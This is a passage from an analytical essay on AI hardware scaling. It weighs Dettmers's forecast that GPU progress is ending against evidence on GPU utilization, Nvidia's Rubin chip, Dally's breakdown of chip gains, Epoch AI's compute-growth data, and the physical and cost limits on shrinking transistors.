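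Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, replied within days. He also leads the team at the company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a chip. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%. Better software could therefore get much more out of existing chips. Fu adds that today's models were trained on old hardware, so they do not yet show what the newest chips can do.

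The 20% figure is a share of the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's report that each of 32,000 H100 chips sustained 390 trillion operations per second while training the Llama 4 Behemoth model with 8-bit numbers. The chip's peak for 8-bit numbers is nearly 2,000 trillion, which gives 20%. The peak for 16-bit numbers is half as high, so the same speed would count as 40%. Meta's run got little benefit from Nvidia's doubling of the peak for 8-bit numbers.

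Dettmers could cite the same figure in his own favour. Arithmetic circuits stand idle partly because data reach them too slowly, particularly in inference. Programmers can rearrange the work to move less data, but they can't make the memory faster.

Programmers could gain from the spare capacity only once. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would multiply the useful arithmetic by five, but real programs do not get close to 100%. At recent rates, price-performance rises fivefold in four years, and the training compute of leading models does so in one. A more realistic rise to 40% utilization would equal 1.7 years of growth in price-performance, or about five months of growth in training compute. The possible gain is larger for inference, where going from 5% to 50% would be a tenfold increase. After that, further growth would again have to come from better chips, more chips, or methods that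 need less computation.

Fu also counts training with 4-bit numbers as an untapped gain. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training a 405-billion-parameter model was 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, and that peak inference speed tripled. The same feature is the last item on Dettmers's list. He and Fu can both be right, because a feature may have no successor and still be largely unused.

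Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects much more. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take almost seven doublings, which would multiply in full only if they were independent, and many probably are not. For instance, shorter numbers and better-organised memory both relieve a shortage of bandwidth, so whichever comes second may achieve less than it would have alone.

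The evidence that models lag behind hardware is good. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Microsoft had its first rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips running in October 2024. OpenAI released a model trained partly on such chips in December 2025 and one trained entirely on them in February 2026, a delay of 14 to 16 months. But a constant delay does not change the rate of growth. If chips stopped improving today, the latest ones would still lead to better models for about a year, and then that source of progress would end too.

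In January 2026, Dettmers and Fu debated these points on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers some of the hardest programming there is. If he is right, engineers will use up the spare capacity sooner, but the total amount of it will not increase.

### The forecast a year later

Nvidia's Rubin chip is the best test so far of Dettmers's claim that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Shilov reports that it was bringing in $20 billion a quarter by November 2026. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate that a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour to buy and run, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. They then compare how many tokens (the pieces of words that a language model produces) a dollar buys on each chip.

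The answer depends on how quickly each user wants the output, and on the age of the software running on the older chip:

| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's gain per dollar over GB200 with 2025 software | Rubin's gain per dollar over GB200 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | a little over 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| 200 | 5 times | 3 times |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison for a buyer, and it still shows a substantial improvement. Dividing the left column by the right suggests that new software made the same GB200 chips about 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive in roughly a year. This supports Fu, since the gain came from previously unused capacity. It also explains some of the larger reported gains. Nvidia's headline claim in July of a tenfold gain per megawatt used the 2025 software as its baseline. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints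 as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) again reported more than ten times the throughput per watt, this time for AI agents.

Training improved much less. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin achieves up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, on the industry's standard training benchmarks. A Rubin chip costs about 1.5 times as much per hour, so performance per dollar rose by a factor of at most 1.3. That is below the recent trend of 1.49 a year, although better software may raise that factor. Dettmers was wrong about inference, but his forecast looks considerably better for training.

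Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra because it uses a new generation of high-bandwidth memory. Dettmers had listed such memory among the features whose gains run out quickly, yet it has produced another large gain. He did say that better versions were worth waiting for, but that is hard to reconcile with his claim that GPUs had essentially stopped improving.

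Dettmers was right about number formats. Rubin can store each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares a 64-bit table, so each weight takes 3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits. For Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, this reduces storage from about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to 1,094. That saves roughly a quarter, whereas moving from 8 bits to 4 saved about half. Rubin also has to do the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which is slower than 4-bit arithmetic, so the new format trades speed for storage, as Dettmers predicted.

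His forecast for racks is harder to assess. Rubin uses the same basic rack of 72 chips as Blackwell. In March 2026, Lockwood saw the rack Nvidia plans to release next and thought it was about half as dense as the version announced a year earlier. That is consistent with racks approaching a limit, but the 2027 deadline has not passed, and Nvidia has not shipped the new design.

Dettmers's claim that scaling produced unimpressive results in 2025 had some basis. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released a huge model in February 2025, announced its retirement two months later and shut it down in July. Cost may have been as much of a reason as quality. But AI advanced rapidly in 2026, and developers kept building very large models. Ibarra and colleagues count Anthropic's Fable 5 among those with several trillion parameters. The supply of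 chips also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Colossus 2 site alone, which several companies share, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, about 46 times what Meta used for Behemoth.

The shorter of Dettmers's two deadlines, December 2026, has arrived, and scaling has not ended. This does not refute his reasoning, because he expected rising costs to end it, and costs have been rising. It is also unclear how much scaling contributed to the progress of 2026, since developers were improving their methods at the same time. If the first models trained on Rubin take as long to appear as those trained on the GB200 did, they will arrive in late 2027, around the time the longer deadline expires. The claim in his title has no deadline, and because his definition of AGI includes physical work, even a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would not disprove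 it.

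## The case that most gains now come from chip design and spending

Dettmers sees Nvidia's reliance on features that it can add only once as a sign that progress is running out. But Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, expects chips to keep improving with little help from smaller transistors, because much the same features have raised performance far more than shrinking has. Meanwhile, AI developers have increased their computing power mainly by spending more. One can see how much shrinking contributed by splitting past growth into its factors, both for a single chip and for the training of whole models.

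### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compares Nvidia's K20X, a graphics processor from 2012, with its H100. Peak speed on neural-network arithmetic rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second to 4,000 trillion, about a thousandfold, so it doubled every year. Kurzweil expected about that pace by now, but for each dollar, and an H100 costs far more than a K20X did. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. He attributes the gains to these factors:

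| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 (10 years) | Share | K20X to B200 (12 years) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | × 16 | 40% | × 32 | 41% |
| More work per instruction | × 12.5 | 37% | × 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing process | × 2.5 | 13% | × 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | × 2 | 10% | × 2 | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | none | 0% | × 2 | 8% |
| Product | × 1,000 | | × 4,800 | |

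The shares in the table are based on logarithms because the factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. The share for the process is ln 2.5 / ln 1,000 = 0.916/6.908, or 13%. A better process alone would have made chips about 10% faster each year. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum named the overall trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive.

Shorter numbers help so much because a chip multiplies much as people do on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Two 32-bit numbers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 such products, while two 8-bit numbers need only 64, a sixteenth as many. In measurements Dally cites for an older process, multiplying two 32-bit integers took 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2, which is about the same ratio. By the same rule, going from 8 bits to 4 should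 give another factor of four, but Dally counts only a factor of two, and the B200's specified speed also only doubles.

Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so Nvidia gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, making the sixteen values cover only the range that group needs. It can also cut off a few extreme numbers to record the rest more precisely. According to a summary of Dally's talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), these techniques make Nvidia's 4-bit format about as accurate as a 6-bit one.

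The gain from instructions comes from doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a processor can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. On a graphics processor this takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5, so about 95% of the energy goes to overhead. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. Its 64 multiplications and 64 additions take 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. That reduces overhead to 21% of the total, and Dally puts it at 11% on current chips.

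Skipping zeros helps only with networks in which half the weights are zero. For other networks, the H100 is 500 times as fast as the K20X. The extra silicon in the B200 is hardly progress. Dally admits that "we kind of cheated a little bit", since Nvidia joined two pieces, each as large as the printing equipment allows, and sells them as one chip.

The factors are also less exact than they look. Dally estimates that energy efficiency improved 1,250 times over the twelve years, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the newer chip must draw about four times the power. Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from running each piece of silicon at higher power, which his list omits.

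### How much credit shrinking deserves

Dally measures the manufacturing process's contribution by performance per watt. This is reasonable because heat has limited chips since Dennard scaling ended. But smaller transistors also leave room for more circuits, and the matrix circuits needed that room. Dally, Turakhia and Han write in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that specialised chips get their efficiency from specialisation but most of their speed from parallelism, with many circuits working at once.

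Shrinking accounts for a larger share of the gains if we count transistors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 7.1 billion transistors for the K20X's generation and 80 billion for the H100, 11.3 times as many. The chip also grew from 551 to 814 square millimetres, so density rose by a factor of 7.6. Dally says the spacing between wires, which he considers the best measure of a process, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. This is consistent with the rise in density, because a 2.76-fold reduction in both directions fits 7.6 times as many transistors in the same area. If shrinking gets credit for all the added density, its share rises from 13% to 29%.

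The speed of the older kind of circuit suggests an upper limit on shrinking's share of the gain. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 performs 8-bit matrix arithmetic about 30 times as fast as general 32-bit arithmetic, so it does the general kind at about 66 trillion operations per second, 17 times the K20X's speed. Dally's thousandfold gain therefore also splits into a factor of 17 from more and faster circuits of the old kind, 30 from matrix circuits and shorter numbers, and 2 from skipping zeros. Even if shrinking produced the entire factor of 17, its share would be 41%. That figure is too high, because the H100 is larger and draws more power, and its designers improved the general circuits as well.

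Two pairs of chips come close to separating the effect of smaller transistors from that of chip design. One pair is NVIDIA's P100 and V100. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres and the V100 has 21.1 billion on 815 (NVIDIA, 2017), so density rose by only about 3%. Both chips draw 300 watts. Yet the V100 does 16-bit arithmetic up to six times as fast, or more than four times as fast for its size. Almost all of that gain came from the V100's matrix circuits, so this pair strongly supports Dally's argument.

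Once the matrix circuits existed, further progress at a fixed number format depended heavily on density. The H100 is the same size as the V100 but has 3.8 times as many transistors. Without skipping zeros, its matrix circuits do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 125 trillion on the V100, a gain of 7.9 times. On the logarithmic scale, the added transistors account for about 64% of that gain. The remaining factor of 2.1 came with 2.3 times the power.

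Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, predicted something like this. Using the specifications of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 graphics processors, they modelled how fast a chip should be, given its transistors, size, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain the model predicted, and credited the rest to better design. The results for specialised chips were sobering:

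| Use | Total gain in speed | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Graphics on graphics processors | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
| An image-recognition network on reprogrammable chips | about 24 times | up to 6 times |

Switching from an ordinary processor to a dedicated mining chip brought an enormous one-time gain. After that, miners got faster chips mostly by moving to newer manufacturing processes. Neural networks gained more from chip design because the field was young, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off as it matured. They conclude in an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that there are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a fixed number of transistors.

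Their study doesn't contradict Dally's figures. He compares a chip designed for graphics with chips designed for neural networks, so his figures include the large one-time gain from specialising. A comparison that begins with the V100 leaves out most of that gain.

### What design can still add

Dally's two largest factors can't grow much more. Removing all the remaining instruction overhead would make today's chips at most 1/0.89, or 1.12, times as fast. Numbers can be halved in length only twice more before they reach a single bit, which would make chips four times as fast if each halving doubles speed as the last one did. Skipping three quarters of the weights instead of half would double speed again. Together these changes would make chips about nine times as fast, provided that networks still work with numbers so short and so many weights removed.

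Dally (2024) similarly expects about a tenfold improvement in efficiency from using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1,250 in twelve years, or 81% a year, and at that pace a tenfold gain takes less than four years. He also expects a factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient models, which would be progress in algorithms.

Even if the number of bits can't be reduced further, each operation could still become more efficient. Dally proposes storing the logarithm of each number, so that multiplying two numbers only requires adding their logarithms, which takes much less circuitry. For 4-bit numbers, this also lowers the worst rounding error to 9%, compared with 13% for the usual floating-point format and 33% for integers. Adding numbers stored this way is awkward, so Dally would sort the products into groups, add up each group, and apply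 the resource-intensive conversion only to the totals. This would make each operation more efficient by some fixed factor, and further gains would require another idea.

### What a dollar buys

A faster chip helps less if its price rises too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. Even so, the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100.

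Epoch AI uses a more careful measure to estimate that price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each value to get bit-operations per second. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Epoch AI then adds up the scores of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid. The result rose from 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025.

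This measure does not count the gain when a shorter format merely doubles speed. That matters for the dispute with Dettmers, because the 49% annual growth comes mostly from other sources and need not end when formats stop getting shorter. From the P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar also grew 49% a year, rising 37-fold in about nine years. Someone who can switch from 16-bit numbers on the P100 to 4-bit numbers on the GB300 gets up to four times as many operations on top of that, or about 150 times as many per dollar.

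Performance per dollar has grown more slowly for a fixed number format on general-purpose circuits. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 32-bit arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, which is 39% a year, or 27-fold in a decade. The newer rate of 49% a year gives 54-fold. The older measure excludes matrix circuits and the two rates cover different periods, so the gap is only a rough estimate of what specialisation added.

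Recent chips also support Dally's view. Wccftech lists both the H100 and the B200 as 4-nanometre chips, so transistors barely shrank between them. Yet Epoch AI finds that the GB200, which uses the B200 design, delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the later GB300 delivered 2.33 times as much. The figure for Google's TPU v6e is 5.88, mainly because its price, unlike Nvidia's, excludes the designer's profit.

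### What drives the growth of training compute

The training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's figures show spending growing 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips therefore account for ln 1.49/(ln 3.5 + ln 1.49), or 24%, of the growth in compute. This estimate is rough because the price-performance figure covers only the period since 2023.

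Another Epoch AI analysis divides the growth in training compute among faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. For leading models since 2018, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of a run by 1.53. Multiplied together, these give growth in compute of 3.6 times a year. The directly measured figure is slightly higher, at 4.2, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. Faster chips account for 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer runs for 33%. To show the increase in chips, Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 graphics processors that Google used for a model in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

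Other data lead to nearly the same answer. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, in which each year performance grew by a factor of 2.5 while hardware costs doubled. Epoch AI's sales figures show that worldwide spending on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, rose from $3.8 billion a quarter in early 2023 to $60 billion a quarter in late 2025.

| What grew | Growth per year | From better chips | From spending and longer runs | Share of better chips |
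|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | × 5.2 | × 1.49 | × 3.5 | 24% |
| Training compute of leading models, since 2018 | × 3.6 | × 1.41 | × 2.6 | 27% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | × 2.5 | × 1.25 | × 2 | 24% |
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2023 to 2025 | × 3.8 | × 1.40 | × 2.7 | 25% |

All four rows rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent. In the second row, "better chips" means faster chips, which may also have cost more.

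Dally attributes more of the growth to faster chips. He says the computing needed to train a leading model rose ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024, with a 5,000-fold gain from faster chips and a 2,000-fold gain from using more of them. On a logarithmic scale, the faster chips' share is 53%. But for the 5,000-fold gain he assumes 4-bit numbers and skipped zeros, which training runs of that period mostly did not use. His period also includes the arrival of matrix circuits, while Epoch AI's begins just after it.

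If better chips supply a quarter of the growth in training compute, and shrinking supplies between 13% and 41% of the improvement in chips, then shrinking accounts for roughly 3% to 10% of that growth. The estimate is rough because it combines speed per chip with speed per dollar, but it is still strong evidence against the claim that shrinking alone has sustained recent AI progress.

The other sources of growth also have limits, and training runs may soon reach their longest useful length. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date and trains it for L years. A longer run does more work, but it has to start earlier, with older hardware and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work is proportional to L × exp(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35 times, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 =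 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With the newer figure of 1.49 for price-performance, it would be eight months. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, the fivefold yearly growth would fall to 5/1.4, or about 3.6 times, unless developers bought chips even faster.

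Leading developers have also expanded faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training compute, so the largest training runs take up a share of the new supply that doubles every year. Epoch AI points out that this can continue for a while because much of the world's AI computing is still used outside the top laboratories. After that, the laboratories' growth will depend on total production.

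If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year, better chips would matter much more. Price-performance, improving at its current pace, would supply 44% of that growth, and spending would have to grow 68% a year to supply the rest. If spending also stopped growing, better chips would be the only remaining source of growth, and training compute would grow by a factor of 1.49 a year instead of five.

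## How much further transistors can shrink

Better chips still depend heavily on higher transistor density, but the names of manufacturing processes are a poor guide to how much further density can rise. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, calls its latest generation N2, for 2 nanometres, but the number is a marketing label. In forecasts by imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chip makers, neighbouring gates at this generation are 48 nanometres apart from centre to centre (Always Be Curious, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, 2026). Transistors are therefore much larger than 2 nanometres, yet several effects already make them hard to shrink.

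### What goes wrong in a small transistor

The gate alone should control the energy barrier in the channel, but the electric field from the drain's voltage also reaches into it. In a long channel, this field fades before it nears the source, but in a short one it lowers the barrier, so current leaks through a transistor that should be off. Engineers working on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the chip industry's joint forecast, projected that this effect would stop channels from shrinking below about 12 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*.

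Electrons can also tunnel, which means passing through a barrier without having enough energy to cross over it. In the simplest quantum-mechanical model, the probability is roughly

exp(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ)

where d is the thickness of the barrier, φ its height, m the electron's effective mass and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Suppose the barrier is 0.4 electronvolts high and the electron moves as if it had a fifth of its normal mass, which are reasonable values for silicon. Shortening the channel by one nanometre then makes tunnelling about 18 times as likely. At 12 nanometres the probability is below 10⁻¹⁵, which is negligible next to the 2 × 10⁻⁷ of electrons that have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier at room temperature. At about 5 nanometres the two leaks are equal, and in anything shorter, tunnelling dominates.

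Constantin cites an estimate that puts the limit at almost the same length, but for a different reason. At a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, the energy needed to switch a silicon transistor is no larger than random heat fluctuations, so the transistor would turn on and off by itself. Both limits depend on the material. A team at Tsinghua University reported a transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate, made from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but making one such device in a laboratory is much easier than putting billions on a chip.

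Very small transistors also differ from one another by chance. Manufacturers traditionally set a transistor's threshold voltage by adding foreign atoms to the silicon, for example one per thousand cubic nanometres. A channel measuring 100 × 100 × 20 nanometres then contains about 200 of these atoms, give or take 14 (the square root of 200), or 7%. A channel of 20 × 20 × 10 nanometres contains about four, give or take two, or 50%. Newer designs largely avoid this variation by leaving the channel almost pure, but differences in the channel's thickness still make transistors differ. A silicon sheet 5 nanometres thick has fewer than 40 layers of atoms, so one missing layer changes the thickness by about 3%. A fault that affects one transistor in a billion will occur about 80 times on a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

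Room for the wiring, though, may run out well before tunnelling becomes a limit. The distance from one gate to the next has to fit the gate itself, insulation on both sides and a metal contact. If that distance is 42 nanometres and the gate is 12 nanometres long, 30 nanometres remain for the insulation and contact. Making the contact narrower raises its resistance, which slows the transistor. The IRDS engineers expected that moving gates much closer together would leave no room for contacts.

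### Printing the pattern

Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive layer. The narrowest line they can print in one exposure is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. For a pattern of repeated lines, k cannot go below 0.25. Through the 2010s, manufacturers used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. By 2020 they had reached the limit of this light and switched to extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres for the most advanced chips, which machines can focus only with mirrors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

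ASML now has two generations of extreme ultraviolet machines and has put a third on its roadmap. In the last row of the table, k is assumed to stay at its present value of about 0.32.

| Machine | Numerical aperture | Narrowest line | Closest spacing of wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 8 nm | 16 nm |
| Hyper-NA (proposed) | 0.75 | about 6 nm | about 12 nm |

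The spacing is twice the line width because each wire needs a gap beside it. imec expects the tightest wire spacing to shrink from 22 nanometres at the N2 generation to between 12 and 16 nanometres in the late 2030s. Standard machines already have to expose the same layer more than once to print 22-nanometre spacing, which takes longer and costs more. High-NA machines reach their limit at 16 nanometres.

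Moving to much shorter wavelengths would be hard. X-rays scatter electrons in whatever they hit, which blurs the image. According to Constantin, the smallest features anyone had printed with X-rays measured 30 nanometres, worse than the best ultraviolet results. Photons also carry more energy at shorter wavelengths, 14 times as much at 13.5 nanometres as at 193, so the same dose of light contains only a fourteenth as many photons. When there are fewer of them, chance makes their distribution less even, which leaves the edges of the printed lines rough.

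### Designs that bought time

Engineers have controlled leakage mainly by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In flat transistors, the gate covered only the top. In 2012 the industry turned the channel into a fin that stands up from the silicon, with the gate on three sides. This worked for about a decade, but fins can only get so tall, and they interfere with each other electrically if they are too close together.

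The current design replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal nanosheets, each with the gate on all four sides. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* says this gives the gate better control even over short channels, and projects that nanosheets will remain in use for at least three generations.

After that, the plan is to stack transistors. Digital circuits use two types, an n-type that conducts when its gate voltage is high and a p-type that conducts when it is low. Today they lie side by side with a gap between them. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one type sits on top of the other, so the pair takes up less area without either transistor getting smaller.

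Estimates of the benefit vary a lot. Jones writes in Soft Machines that stacking essentially doubles density, while Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, which is a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. The lowest figure comes from the assumptions in *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026), which draw on the 2024 edition of the IRDS and other literature. A standard cell is the building block from which designers assemble logic circuits, and its height is usually given as a number of wire spacings. In that study it changes as follows:

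- Nanosheets: 46 nm between gates × 4 wires × 20 nm = 3,680 nm²
- Stacked pair: 44 nm between gates × 3.5 wires × 18 nm = 2,772 nm²

The stacked cell is only 1.33 times as dense as a four-wire nanosheet cell. But four wires is very compact for a nanosheet cell, and imec expects 5.5 at that stage, which would make the stacked cell 1.83 times as dense. So the benefit of stacking depends partly on how compact engineers can make ordinary nanosheet cells first.

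Stacked pairs work in the laboratory. Samsung has built them with gates 42 nanometres apart, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), and TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit of around 1,000 transistors. In June, IBM (2026) announced its own version, called nanostack and labelled "0.7 nm". ABI Research's *IBM Nanostack Signals the Next Phase of AI Silicon Scaling* reports that IBM expects the first use within five years. However, the expected date has been getting later. In 2024 SemiWiki expected stacked pairs around 2029, and the 2023 edition of the IRDS put them in 2031. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* reports that imec expects their development to be complete in 2034.

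### Where the curve bends

Since process names are no longer reliable, Jones measures transistors by their footprint, the distance between gates multiplied by the distance between wires. From 1994 to 2002 this area shrank fast enough to double density every 2.2 years. The next generations of flat transistors, up to 2009, fell slightly behind that pace. Fins then prolonged the trend for about another decade, but the shrinking clearly levels off at the 2-nanometre generation.

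The roadmaps show no return to the old rate. In the 2023 edition of the IRDS, dimensions stop shrinking once stacked transistor pairs arrive, and further density must come from stacking whole layers of circuits. imec is more optimistic, with a roadmap that runs to 2041, but TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) notes that the distance between gates stays at about 42 nanometres from the A10 generation in 2030 until A5 in the mid-2030s. The density column below comes from multiplying the distance between gates by the height of a standard cell.

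| Generation | Year | Distance between gates | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density rises by a factor of 3.2 over twelve years, or 10% a year, which doubles it every seven years. Moving the gates closer together contributes a factor of only 1.23 (48/39). Shorter cells contribute the remaining factor of 2.64, much of it through stacking. By Jones's measure of footprint, which ignores stacking, imec's figures give only about a doubling by 2038. The pace of 1994 to 2002 would have given a factor of 44.

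Density growth of 10% a year from shrinking and stacking would still supply about a quarter of the current 49% yearly growth in price-performance, if performance rose in proportion to density and the cost per square millimetre of chip stayed the same.

### One generation then and now

TSMC plans to begin producing A14 in 2028. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 offers 14% more performance or 23% less power than N2P, an improved version of N2. Customers have to choose one of these gains or take some of each, whereas a step of Dennard scaling both made transistors faster and reduced the power each one used.

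We can compare the two steps using a chip with a fixed area and power supply. TSMC says A14 fits 1.2 times as much on a chip as N2, and N2P should be about as dense as N2. At N2P's speed, 1.2 times as many circuits, each drawing 0.77 times the power, would use 1.2 × 0.77 = 0.92 of the old power, leaving 8% to increase speed. A14 can run 14% faster instead of using 23% less power, so power must rise roughly with the square of speed, and the spare 8% makes the chip about 4% faster. The total gain is 1.2 × 1.04, or 1.25 times.

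| | One Dennard step | A14 over N2P |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| Speed | × 1.4 | up to × 1.14 at equal power |
| Energy per operation | × 0.34 | × 0.77 at equal speed |
| Computing from the same area and power | × 2.9 | × 1.25 |

Matching one step of Dennard scaling would take nearly five steps like A14. At three years per step, roughly the interval between N2 and A14, that would take about 14 years.

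TSMC's other new processes offer even smaller gains. A16, which enters production at the end of 2026, runs 8 to 10% faster than N2P or uses 15 to 20% less power, and is 8 to 10% denser, according to VLSI Symposium. TSMC achieves this density by moving the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, so the transistors don't need to shrink. TSMC (2026) says that A13, due in 2029, will take up 6% less area than A14, and that N2U, a last refinement of N2P, will raise density by 2 to 3%.

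### Why on-chip memory shrinks more slowly

Processors keep the data they need most in static random-access memory (SRAM), which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. TSMC's densest cell has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres since 2020, across three process generations, according to *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. TSMC's A14 process is supposed to bring it below 0.017, which would increase density 1.24 times in eight years. At that pace, density doubles every 26 years.

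The main reason is the gap between n-type and p-type transistors, which has barely shrunk from one generation to the next. In logic circuits, placing wires closer together made up for this. A memory cell alternates between the two types, so the gaps take up much of its area, as Futurum Group's *Look Past IBM’s 0.7nm Label* explains. Random variation between transistors adds to the problem, because the cell holds its bit by balancing two halves whose transistors have to match closely, and smaller transistors match less well.

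*台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (IT之家, 2026) gives A14's memory density as 48 megabits per square millimetre, 1.28 times that of N2P. This gain is slightly larger than a smaller memory cell alone would give, and the rest presumably comes from tighter packing of the circuits that read and write the cells.

Memory that shrinks slowly limits the density of the whole chip, much as in Amdahl's law. TSMC calculates chip density for a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. If logic becomes 1.25 times as dense and nothing else shrinks, the chip needs 0.5/1.25 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 of its former area, so overall density rises by only 11%. Even if the logic took up no space, the chip would be only twice as dense. For A14, with memory 1.28 times as dense, the same calculation gives 0.83 of the former area, which matches TSMC's factor of 1.2.

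Stacked pairs should help memory more than logic, because a thin insulating layer between the upper and lower transistors replaces the gap between the two types. SemiWiki expected them to cut the area of a memory cell nearly in half. Judging by the recent pace, that would be the largest improvement in decades, but designers couldn't repeat it once the gap was gone.

### The cost of another generation

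A physically possible process can still be too expensive to be worth using. Each extreme ultraviolet machine costs more than $100 million, and each additional exposure takes up more of its time. Factories are also expensive. TSMC's latest addition to its plans in Arizona alone amounts to $100 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026).

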